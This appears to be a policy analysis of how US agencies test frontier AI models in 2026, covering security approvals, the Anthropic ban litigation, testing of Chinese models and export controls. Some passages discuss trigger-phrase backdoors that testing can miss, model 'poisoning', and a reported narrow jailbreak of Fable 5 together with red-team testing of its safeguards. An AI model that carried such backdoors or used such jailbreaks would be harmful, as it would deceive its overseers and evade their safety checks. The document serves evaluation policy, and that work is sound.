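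An unreleased model could not meet these criteria, because it is not on sale and has no government customers. The fast track therefore helps evaluators who want to test the product that civil servants use, with its safeguards on. FedRAMP helps frontier evaluators more through its approvals of ordinary cloud services. The big cloud companies already hold approvals for renting out machines and storage, so an agency that builds its test system there can reuse their evidence on things like locked data centres and hardware maintenance, and document only its own part.

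FedRAMP is also a useful precedent for evaluators because it approves a service, and the company can change the model inside. OpenAI's approved service included GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and in August the company added its GPT-5.6 models through the same service (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). An evaluator can ask for a similar ATO that covers the rig and allows the model to be replaced. A new model would then need a notice and perhaps a short check. The security official may well object that a more capable model is also more likely to break out of the rig, so the application has to show that the isolation doesn't depend on the model being weak.

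### Choosing where to run the test

An evaluator can use the agency's main network, a separate research environment, or the developer's servers.

The main network already has an ATO, staff accounts and a help desk. Adding an approved chatbot may need only a modest change to the existing approval, so the network is a sensible place to test how well a model summarises documents. It is a bad place to test an agent that writes attacks, because the official who approves changes must also protect everyone's email. The IT department also decides which software runs and which outside addresses the machines can reach, so evaluators control almost none of what a serious capability test needs to vary.

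A separate research environment needs its own authorization to operate (ATO), but the official who grants it has less to protect. The evaluators can install new software, keep their test questions private and, if they have the weights, run and retrain the model themselves. The main drawbacks are the money and time needed to build the system, secure it and keep its paperwork current. The evaluators also have to prove that the environment is isolated, and several tests in 2026 failed to maintain isolation.

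*AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes one such environment, a testbed that NIST has built and to which developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the models on data the developers have not seen, so the models cannot have learned the answers in training, and it protects submissions as controlled unclassified information. The first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. A part of NIST other than CAISI runs the programme. AITE shows that a standards agency can take custody of other people's models under existing security rules. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic would hand over a frontier model's weights on those terms. LawAI notes that a recent defence law has provisions on "Digital Sandboxes for AI", so the Pentagon may get a similar environment.

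An evaluator that tests the model on the developer's servers can start soonest and never has to guard the weights, but it loses much of its independence. The developer can see the questions unless it agrees not to look, and it controls the model version, the query limits and when access ends. The evaluator also has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one the public will get. It is debatable whether the developer's interface needs FedRAMP approval, but the government computers that send the questions need an ATO either way. Secret questions cannot go to an ordinary commercial server.

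An evaluator can split the test between the developer's servers, which run the model, and government machines, which run the simulated network it attacks, the scaffolding and the scoring software. The ATO then covers only the government's part of the setup, which changes little when a new model arrives.

Little is public about where CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute run their tests. NIST's March briefing does not say whose machines CAISI uses. CAISI's agreements make the split arrangement the most likely one for unreleased American models. For Chinese models with public weights, CAISI must have used its own machines or rented some. UK AISI publishes Inspect, a software toolkit for evaluations, which can query a developer's interface or run a model locally and gives agents a separate sandbox to work in. This also fits the split arrangement. When the British government founded the institute,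 it promised priority access to national supercomputers, which would help with tests that need the weights.

CAISI has completed evaluations, so any approvals it needed did not stop its work. They may have slowed it down or kept it from getting deeper kinds of access.

### What a delay costs

METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the time horizons of AI models were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. If the doubling rate holds, time horizons grow by a factor of roughly 2^(T/3.6) during a wait of T months for security approval.

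| Delay | Growth in time horizons | Delay measured in 30-day testing windows | Official timing of about this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 1.2 times | 1.2 | FedRAMP's typical review in mid-2025 |
| 2 months | 1.5 times | 2 | Wait for the first full Class C certification |
| 3.5 months | 2 times | 3.6 | First approvals in the Moderate pilot |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 6 | None |
| 12 months | 10 times | 12 | Average FedRAMP authorization before the reforms (over a year) |

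Suppose an evaluator designs a test for models that can complete eight-hour tasks. Six months later, the best models can complete tasks of about 25 hours, and after a year, about 80 hours, or two working weeks. If the test has no tasks longer than eight hours, the newest models may pass nearly all of it, leaving the evaluator unable to measure the limit of their abilities.

The best available models improve while the model waiting to be tested stays the same. If the evaluator tests the old model, the results describe something weaker than what people are already using. If the evaluator switches to the newest model, the old one will have gone into use without a government test.

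Executive Order 14409 allows 30 days for testing. An agency that applied for approval on the day the model arrived would miss the whole window, even if the process took only five weeks. A ten-day security check on each new model would use up a third of the window, although time horizons would grow by only about 7% in that time.

These figures assume that the agency starts from nothing and cannot begin testing until it gets approval. An agency with a standing test rig goes through the long delay only once, and staff can write tasks while they wait. The calculation also assumes steady growth, but models improve in jumps, when developers release new ones. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the factors are weak evidence of how fast models are improving at biology. A time horizon ten times as long also does not make a model ten times as dangerous.

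### Attempts to speed approval

In a January strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, listed ATOs among the "blockers" that slow its use of AI. The memorandum set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in a statute. It also called for rapid reciprocity, in which one office accepts an approval another has already granted. Officials must have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release.

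Reciprocity could help evaluators a lot, because if one military office had approved a test rig, others could copy it without repeating the assessment. The waivers could help too, because much of the paperwork for an ATO is required by policy, not statute. But the list of blockers also includes "test and evaluation", so the board could excuse new systems from evaluation as well as excusing evaluators from security forms. The memorandum's emphasis on speed makes that a real possibility. The 30-day target doesn't help with pre-deployment testing, since the 30 days start only once the model is public.

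The Pentagon is also trying to replace the approval process. Arrington's successor, Kirsten Davies, said the department was already overhauling it and would monitor threats continuously instead of checking compliance at intervals, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. But GovCon Wire's *DOW Preparing Major Overhaul of Cybersecurity Compliance Process, CISO Says* (2026) reports that the department's security chief, Aaron Bishop, still calls the current process too slow and heavy on paperwork, though Arrington had promised a fast track in April 2025. CSET's study gives more reason for doubt, since it found that more than a decade of attention, including an Air Force fast track in 2019, had not solved the problem.

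President Trump signed a broader directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June 2026, three days after the executive order on frontier models. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their purchasing processes so they can adopt the newest models quickly. The public text does not mention ATOs, though a classified annex may. It calls for a plan that includes an "AI test range" for national security, if Congress provides the money. A shared range with one approval could spare each agency from building and authorizing its own. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing AI, and exchanges through which national security agencies can share models across separate networks.

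NSPM-11 includes a rule on ending contracts with suppliers whose conduct conflicts with the memorandum's policies. The rule allows exceptions of up to a year for "test and evaluation arrangements", but these do not exempt a test system from security approval. The memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, so CAISI would benefit from it mainly through joint work with the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies.

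CAISI has its own agreement with GSA, from March 2026. GSA says CAISI will supply tools and advice for testing models on the USAi platform and help write checklists that other agencies can use. This may save an agency from repeating someone else's evaluation before it adopts a tool, but the agreement does not waive or shorten any security approval, for CAISI or anyone else.

#### Does slow adoption mean slow testing?

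The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that purchasing rules and technology regulations make it hard for agencies to adopt new AI tools quickly. Much of the paper's evidence is about purchasing. Agencies told government auditors about long delays, and the Pentagon has to divide its spending into research, procurement and maintenance even though a software company does all three at once. These are real obstacles for a buyer, but CAISI gets most of its access to unreleased models without buying anything.

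The institute's evidence on AI agents is more relevant to security approval. The institute reports that some agencies have delayed or dropped plans to use agents because they lack clear guidance on how to secure them. It recommends that NIST write this guidance, with different levels of protection for different uses. The guidance could also help evaluators, because a security official who has a standard for isolating agents has less reason to refuse a test setup that includes them.

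The argument partly applies to testing, because a test rig and an office tool both need an ATO and a slow security office would delay both. But the institute gives no figures for how long ATOs take or how many AI projects they have stopped. It says CAISI is held back by a lack of money and staff and by the lack of a focused mission, and does not list security approval as a barrier. The paper argues for a bigger budget, which may explain the emphasis. Still, the institute campaigns against red tape, so it had good reason to mention ATOs if CAISI's staff were complaining about them.

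## Testing a model whose maker or software is banned

A developer can pass the government's security checks and still lose its government work to a ban. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting. From June 2025 its Claude models also had FedRAMP High approval and Pentagon approval at impact levels 4 and 5. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, apparently the first time the government had given an American company that designation. Staff at several agencies then had to work out whether they could still test its models.

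### How the ban came about

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* of 27 August 2026.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

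On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

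The next afternoon President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

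An evaluator has to keep these measures apart, because they covered different people and the courts treated them differently.

| Measure | Whom or what it covered | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency | A California court suspended it on 26 March and ruled against it on 27 August |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Everyone who does business with the military, even in unrelated work | Same as above |
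| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, 3 March | Purchases for the Pentagon's national security systems | Same as above |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, 3 March | Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, whether the Pentagon or a contractor put it there | In force; an appeals court upheld it on 25 September |
| Davies's memos, 6 March and 2 April | All Pentagon systems, and contractors' work for the Pentagon | The deadline for removal passed on 29 September |

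Davies reserved the power to grant exceptions. According to CBS News, a unit had to show that its work was critical to a mission and directly supported national security operations, and that it had "no viable alternative" to Anthropic's products. It also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that an exception could outlast the phase-out only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances".

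An evaluator might struggle to meet all of these terms. It could easily show that it has "no viable alternative," because nobody can test Mythos by testing another model. The evaluator would find it harder to argue that a test of what a criminal might do with a model directly supports a military operation.

The April memo restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found the two memos almost identical, except that Davies had dropped the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Davies may have reworded the memo to comply with the California court, which had suspended part of the ban a week before the April memo but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers for lawful reasons. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*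 (2026) reported on 11 September that the phase-out was nearly complete for classified work.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue twice, and it filed both cases on 9 March. An ordinary federal court can hear a challenge to a designation under Section 3252, but Congress gave challenges under Section 4713 exclusively to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March suspending the social media posts and the Section 3252 designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk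 explained that Anthropic was from then on barred from Pentagon contracts but could work with the rest of the government, and that defense contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government's entire rationale came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, the government argued that the company might "poison" a later version before delivering it. Lin concluded that officials had really wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated the First Amendment. The ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

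The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" to mean only controlling something skilfully, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deception. Henderson objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk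 as soon as it is willing and able to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shares this objection.

Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. Civilian evaluators such as CAISI, CISA and the NNSA can work with Anthropic, but the surviving designation still applies to the NSA and other Pentagon bodies. That may change, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

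#### Could testing have replaced the ban?

A Section 3252 designation requires the defense secretary to find that no "less intrusive measures" would reduce the risk. Testing is an obvious candidate. Cloud companies and the Pentagon already tested each new Claude model before the military deployed it, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests. Lin noted that the government's evidence did not explain why the tests would miss hidden biases or a gradual change in behaviour.

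The government could fairly have answered that testing can miss hidden sabotage, though its record does not include that argument. A saboteur could train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and evaluators who didn't know the phrase could ask thousands of questions without triggering the behavior. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the same limit on testing would apply to the models that replace Anthropic's.

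The D.C. Circuit's reasoning makes testing less relevant. If the risk comes from a company's willingness to enforce contract terms, evaluating the model cannot remove it.

### Which agencies could reach Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to about 40 organisations. The president's order had been suspended for 12 days by then, so the Pentagon was the only part of government under a formal ban. The accounts of who got the model come almost entirely from anonymous officials.

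The NSA is part of the Pentagon and therefore faced the strictest rules. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cites two sources who said the agency was using the model anyway, one of whom said its use was spreading within the Pentagon. This was not necessarily a breach, because units had until the autumn to remove Anthropic's products, although adding a new one seems inconsistent with an order to phase them out. It is unclear whether the NSA was evaluating Mythos. Most other organisations with access were using it to look for flaws in their own networks.

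Since June, Executive Order 14409 has required the NSA's director to decide which models pass the secret threshold for cyber capability. Anthropic's models are among the most likely to pass it, and the NSA can hardly judge them well without running them. No one has said publicly whether Davies granted the agency an exception or whether it still had the model after 29 September.

Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reports that CAISI was testing Mythos in April. Other offices in the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's products off their systems in early March, so the department was testing Anthropic's newest model after removing Claude as an office tool. The injunction came before Mythos, so this doesn't show that officials treated testing as exempt from the ban. No public information shows whether CAISI kept testing Claude during the four weeks when the president's order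 was in force.

CISA had no access in April, two sources told Axios, although Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do. Officials have never established why. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, had told its staff in early March to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall, and that block may still have been in place. CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director told Congress that resources were "more limited than I would like". Or Anthropic may not have included CISA among the first 40 organisations to get access. Access was more orderly in the UK, where the NSA's counterparts said they had it through UK AISI.

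By July a CISA team was using Mythos to scan government software and had found a "large number" of vulnerabilities, according to CPO Magazine's *Inside Sources Claim CISA is Using Mythos to Find Security Vulnerabilities*, which relays a Reuters story based on unnamed insiders. The injunction had suspended the ban for civilian agencies in March, so CISA needed no exception, although the magazine describes the ban as still in force.

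If these accounts are right, the agency under the strictest ban had the model in April while an agency under no enforceable ban did not, so the legal text can't be the main explanation for which agencies got it. Anthropic's choice of partners, each agency's standing with the White House and its technical readiness are all plausible explanations, but the public evidence is too thin to rank them.

#### A prohibition nobody had written down

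Other agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos. The office replied by email that it was looking into this, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. An unnamed administration official told Axios that the government "has a responsibility to evaluate every model", but at that stage nobody had told the agencies how to do so.

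The confusion lasted into June. In Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, five anonymous people described frustration among the chief information officers who run agencies' computer systems. One said that many of these officers "are arbitrarily blocked" and that a "general prohibition" applied to anyone who wanted to deal further with Anthropic. The same person blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House body, for keeping decisions about AI models away from the agencies. Another person said the office had never briefed them on Mythos.

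Another, more cautious source in the story said that views varied between agencies and that the cyber director's office had sometimes lobbied for wider access. The chief information officers wanted Mythos mainly to find and fix flaws in their own networks. Their complaints are good evidence that staff didn't know what the rules allowed, but they don't show that anyone cancelled an evaluation.

The "general prohibition" matters to evaluators because, if the account is accurate, civilian officials were still obeying a ban more than two months after a judge had suspended it. A court order like this doesn't require a cautious manager to approve anything, and the manager may never hear of it.

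The General Services Administration changed course more visibly. On 27 February it suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, the platform where agencies try out AI tools. By September it was offering Claude to agencies for a dollar per user (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). The Pentagon did not follow. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described an administration not fully aligned on the company. A test involving both civilian and military staff could therefore be lawful only for the civilians.

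### The nuclear tests of Claude

The NNSA provides the clearest sign that the ban affected an evaluator. It had been testing since April 2024, in a top-secret environment, whether Claude would reveal dangerous nuclear information (Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024)). In August 2025 the agency and Anthropic announced a tool for detecting when people use AI to seek nuclear weapons knowledge for harmful ends.

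On 2 March 2026, the first working day after the president's post, the NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that it funded "where Anthropic's AI model or AI capability is being used". It also issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. Lin's ruling cites both the pause instruction and the stop-work orders from the government's own files, so this part of the account doesn't rely on anonymous officials. On 6 March, an NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

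The pause probably stopped the nuclear tests. Its wording is broad enough to cover them, since testing a model involves using it. The stop-work orders are further evidence. Agencies send them to contractors, so the NNSA must have halted work that Anthropic was doing for it, as well as its own employees' use of Claude. But the nuclear laboratories may also have used Claude for ordinary research and programming, and Lin's ruling does not list the projects that stopped, so it is not certain that the tests were among them.

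The 26 March injunction removed the legal basis for the pause, and in August Lin ruled that the Energy Department had acted unlawfully. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said whether or when the tests resumed. If the pause was still in effect on 7 April, Mythos Preview reached its first users without an NNSA check, and no other civilian body could have done that work.

The NNSA's notice contained no exception for testing, and the officials who wrote it probably had no time to consider one. The Pentagon got a six-month phase-out because Claude was already part of its operations. Nobody asked for a similar phase-out for a programme meant to find out whether Claude was dangerous. A sudden stop makes least sense for such a programme, because officials who believe a company's model is a threat have more reason to test it.

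### Banned Chinese models

American agencies have also banned DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot, from many staff devices. The Navy and NASA did so in January 2025. In March 2025, press reports said that Commerce Department bureaus had told staff not to open DeepSeek's apps or websites on government equipment. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, has since evaluated DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

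These facts are compatible because a model is different from a chatbot service. When a civil servant types a question into DeepSeek's app, the app sends the text to the company's servers in China, which agencies want to prevent. An evaluator who downloads the published weights and runs them on a government machine sends nothing to the company. After the download, the machine doesn't need an internet connection. Such a test can be consistent with the purpose of the ban and, in many cases, with its wording.

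CAISI also has a mandate for this work. NIST lists among the centre's duties evaluating "adversary" systems, including checking them for backdoors and other covert behaviour, and assessing how widely foreign AI is adopted at home and abroad. An official who challenged a DeepSeek test would therefore be challenging one of the centre's stated purposes. The list also covers American systems, but in March 2026 the president's order to stop all use of Anthropic's technology was an obstacle to testing Claude. For those four weeks, a civilian evaluator probably had a clearer legal path to testing DeepSeek's models than Anthropic's.

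Running the weights still carries some risk. Some published models come with custom code that a computer must run to load them, and the model might insert weaknesses into software it writes. Evaluators can deal with both risks by running the model on isolated machines and wiping them afterwards.

Testing the weights also leaves questions about the service unanswered. The company may run a different version on its servers, add filters or political instructions, or store what users type. Studying these things requires an account with the banned service, which the device rules forbid, so the evaluator needs a formal exception or a contractor working on its own equipment.

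Some bans allow for testing. The 2022 law that removed TikTok from federal devices requires agencies to make exceptions for law enforcement, national security activities and security researchers, and to document how they will limit the risk. Bans on DeepSeek vary more, because many began as internal notices to staff. A short notice telling employees not to "download, view or access" a product doesn't make clear whether the ban was meant to cover testing. If "product" includes the model's weights, even downloading them for use on an isolated machine could break the rule.

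Chinese models have been easier to test under a ban mainly because their weights are public. Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, so a government evaluator can get the model only from the company or from a cloud provider acting for it. A ban on dealing with the company cuts off both routes.

### Checking whether a ban covers a test

An evaluator should first check the ban's exact wording and which systems it covers. Section 3252 applies to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. An isolated test rig at a military laboratory might fall outside that category. But Davies's memos covered every Pentagon system and network, including the rig, so the laboratory would have needed to check the memos as well as the statute.

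The wording of each ban also affects whether testing is allowed. The president banned "all use", which most officials would take to include testing. Hegseth banned "commercial activity", which arguably leaves out an unpaid testing agreement. Anthropic argued from the start that Hegseth lacked the power to ban even that much, because a Section 3252 designation could reach only Pentagon contract work (*Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*). *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers decided it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defense projects, while Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's and the Pentagon's direction and look for other suppliers.

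A ban can also affect a test by covering the evaluator's tools. The Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors on 9 July to report any use of Anthropic's products in their systems by 1 August and to remove them by 1 September. Evaluators often use one model to grade another's answers or to write realistic test files. A contractor that graded with Claude would have to switch to a different model, even when testing OpenAI's or Google's systems, and check that the new grader's scores are comparable with the old grader's. Breaking Defense points out that users may not know which of their software relies on Anthropic.

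Next, the evaluator needs to know who can grant an exception. At the Pentagon, one named person could do so under published criteria, so a team could at least write the application. The president's post named nobody, and civilian agencies asked the budget office, which had no answer ready. The June memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, handles exceptions better. It allows exceptions for testing that can last a year, which is enough time to finish a test and find another way to get access to the company's later models.

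Even a clear exception helps little if staff don't know about it, and news of the Anthropic ban spread slowly and unevenly. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on 21 May, seven weeks after Davies's second memo. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, hastily rejected a request to authorize a Claude model on Saturday, 28 February, on the ground that "use of the model is strictly prohibited". An evaluator waiting for a security approval that weekend would have received the same answer and would have had to reapply after the injunction.

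The safest course is to get a written decision from the official who controls the ban before the test begins, and to give a copy to the security office that approves the system. The decision should name the model, the machines and the people involved, because a new manager may not honor a general assurance that "research is fine". It should also cover contractors. A civilian team testing Claude in late 2026 needs no exception for itself, but if it rents its test environment from a company that runs the same system for the Pentagon, that company may refuse to load the model.

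## Export controls and evaluators' nationality

A written permission that names the people on a test should also give their nationalities, because American export law can apply to foreigners on the team. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models and to access to them, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. The order targeted foreigners, but some American government testers also lost access.

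### When access counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations govern what American companies may send abroad. Their "deemed export" rule covers technology and source code, and treats releasing either to a foreign person as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, and that the term also includes organisations incorporated outside the US. A British researcher on a work visa is therefore a foreign person, but one with a green card is not.

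Whether the rule applies to a test depends on what the tester receives. Handing over a model's weights is probably a release, because the weights are the technology itself. Letting someone prompt the model is much less clearly a release, because that person never sees its weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access alone to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

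Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay finds the reply weak because the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code.

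If the essay is right, a team of mixed nationality can question a model through a developer's interface without a licence, but may need one to hold controlled weights. Published weights should raise fewer licensing problems, because the regulations exempt software already widely circulated.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, under which a model's answer might be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. This should worry evaluators more, because most chatbot users would never see such an answer, but an evaluator testing a model for weapons knowledge with its safeguards off is trying to get one. A foreign colleague who reads the transcripts could then be receiving a deemed export, even if nobody on the team has access to the weights.

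### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to find and fix security flaws.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story republished by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to impose a licence requirement on one company confidentially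 and without first writing a general rule. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer.

Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. He cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, but the letter applied to all foreigners, including those from allied countries. Officials gave their reasons to journalists instead. In Axios' *Scoop*, one official says that another company had claimed it could jailbreak the model (get round its safeguards) and that Anthropic had declined to pause the release. The other company was Amazon. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also blamed Anthropic for refusing to fix the problem (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*).

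The official who spoke to Axios gave a second reason: the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems. A better filter on Fable would address the complaint about the jailbreak, but the government would still need time to repair its networks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, later told Congress that no interagency review had preceded the order and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

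Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called the order a misunderstanding. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one working exploit that Fable 5 had produced. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than 100 security specialists from other companies also wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at such work.

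On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also causes more refusals of harmless programming requests.

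#### What government testers had found

The department that issued the order also houses CAISI, which tests Anthropic's models before release. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that none of them found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic does not say how many hours each tester spent or which American agencies took part.

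Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that CAISI tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published these results, and officials had reportedly told it that month to stop publishing its assessments. The public therefore knows CAISI's findings only through Anthropic, whose product it was testing. The account also does not specify what CAISI had told Lutnick before he signed the letter.

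A favourable test and a successful jailbreak can both be genuine, because safeguards that stop every broad attack may still let through a narrow one. Amazon's researchers needed only one narrow attack, and the dispute was over whether such a gap justified withdrawing the model. Nobody had set a standard for deciding that. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find.

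Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes an anonymous legal expert who feared that developers would stop volunteering for tests if the government could act so harshly on results the developers thought were wrong. Anthropic instead offered the government earlier access to models and safeguards, technical staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for their tests. But it made the offer in the post announcing the end of the controls, so the offer is weak evidence of what a developer under less pressure would do.

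### How the NSA lost Mythos 5

Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June, according to two anonymous sources cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. One said some analysts had learned of the change on a Friday. The other thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

According to a US official cited in a social media post by The Economist's defence editor, the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, no longer had Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press story carried by KIRO 7, also reports an official's statement that intelligence agencies had tested the model through Glasswing. The NSA declined to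 comment.

Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, had told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The official quoted by the Associated Press said that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily exploited them. Even by that account, the order interrupted the red teams' search for vulnerabilities in classified networks, although the government had said it issued the order partly because it needed time to fix such vulnerabilities.

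The order, as reported, did not stop Americans at the NSA from using Mythos 5. The agency lost the model because it was a member of Glasswing, a company programme that had by then grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off everyone. Members of such a programme depend on the company's decisions about who belongs, which version they get and when access ends. They are also exposed to other members' legal problems.

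CAISI seems to have fared better. Anthropic built the improved safeguards after 12 June, and CAISI had tested them by 30 June, before any customer could use Fable 5 again, so it must have had some form of access while the public product was off. This was probably because it worked under its own agreement with Anthropic, though the company also needed CAISI's opinion at the time. An agency that depends on a model for security testing could ask for its own agreement, with a clause on what happens if the government restricts the model. A copy on machines the agency controls would be even safer, since Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

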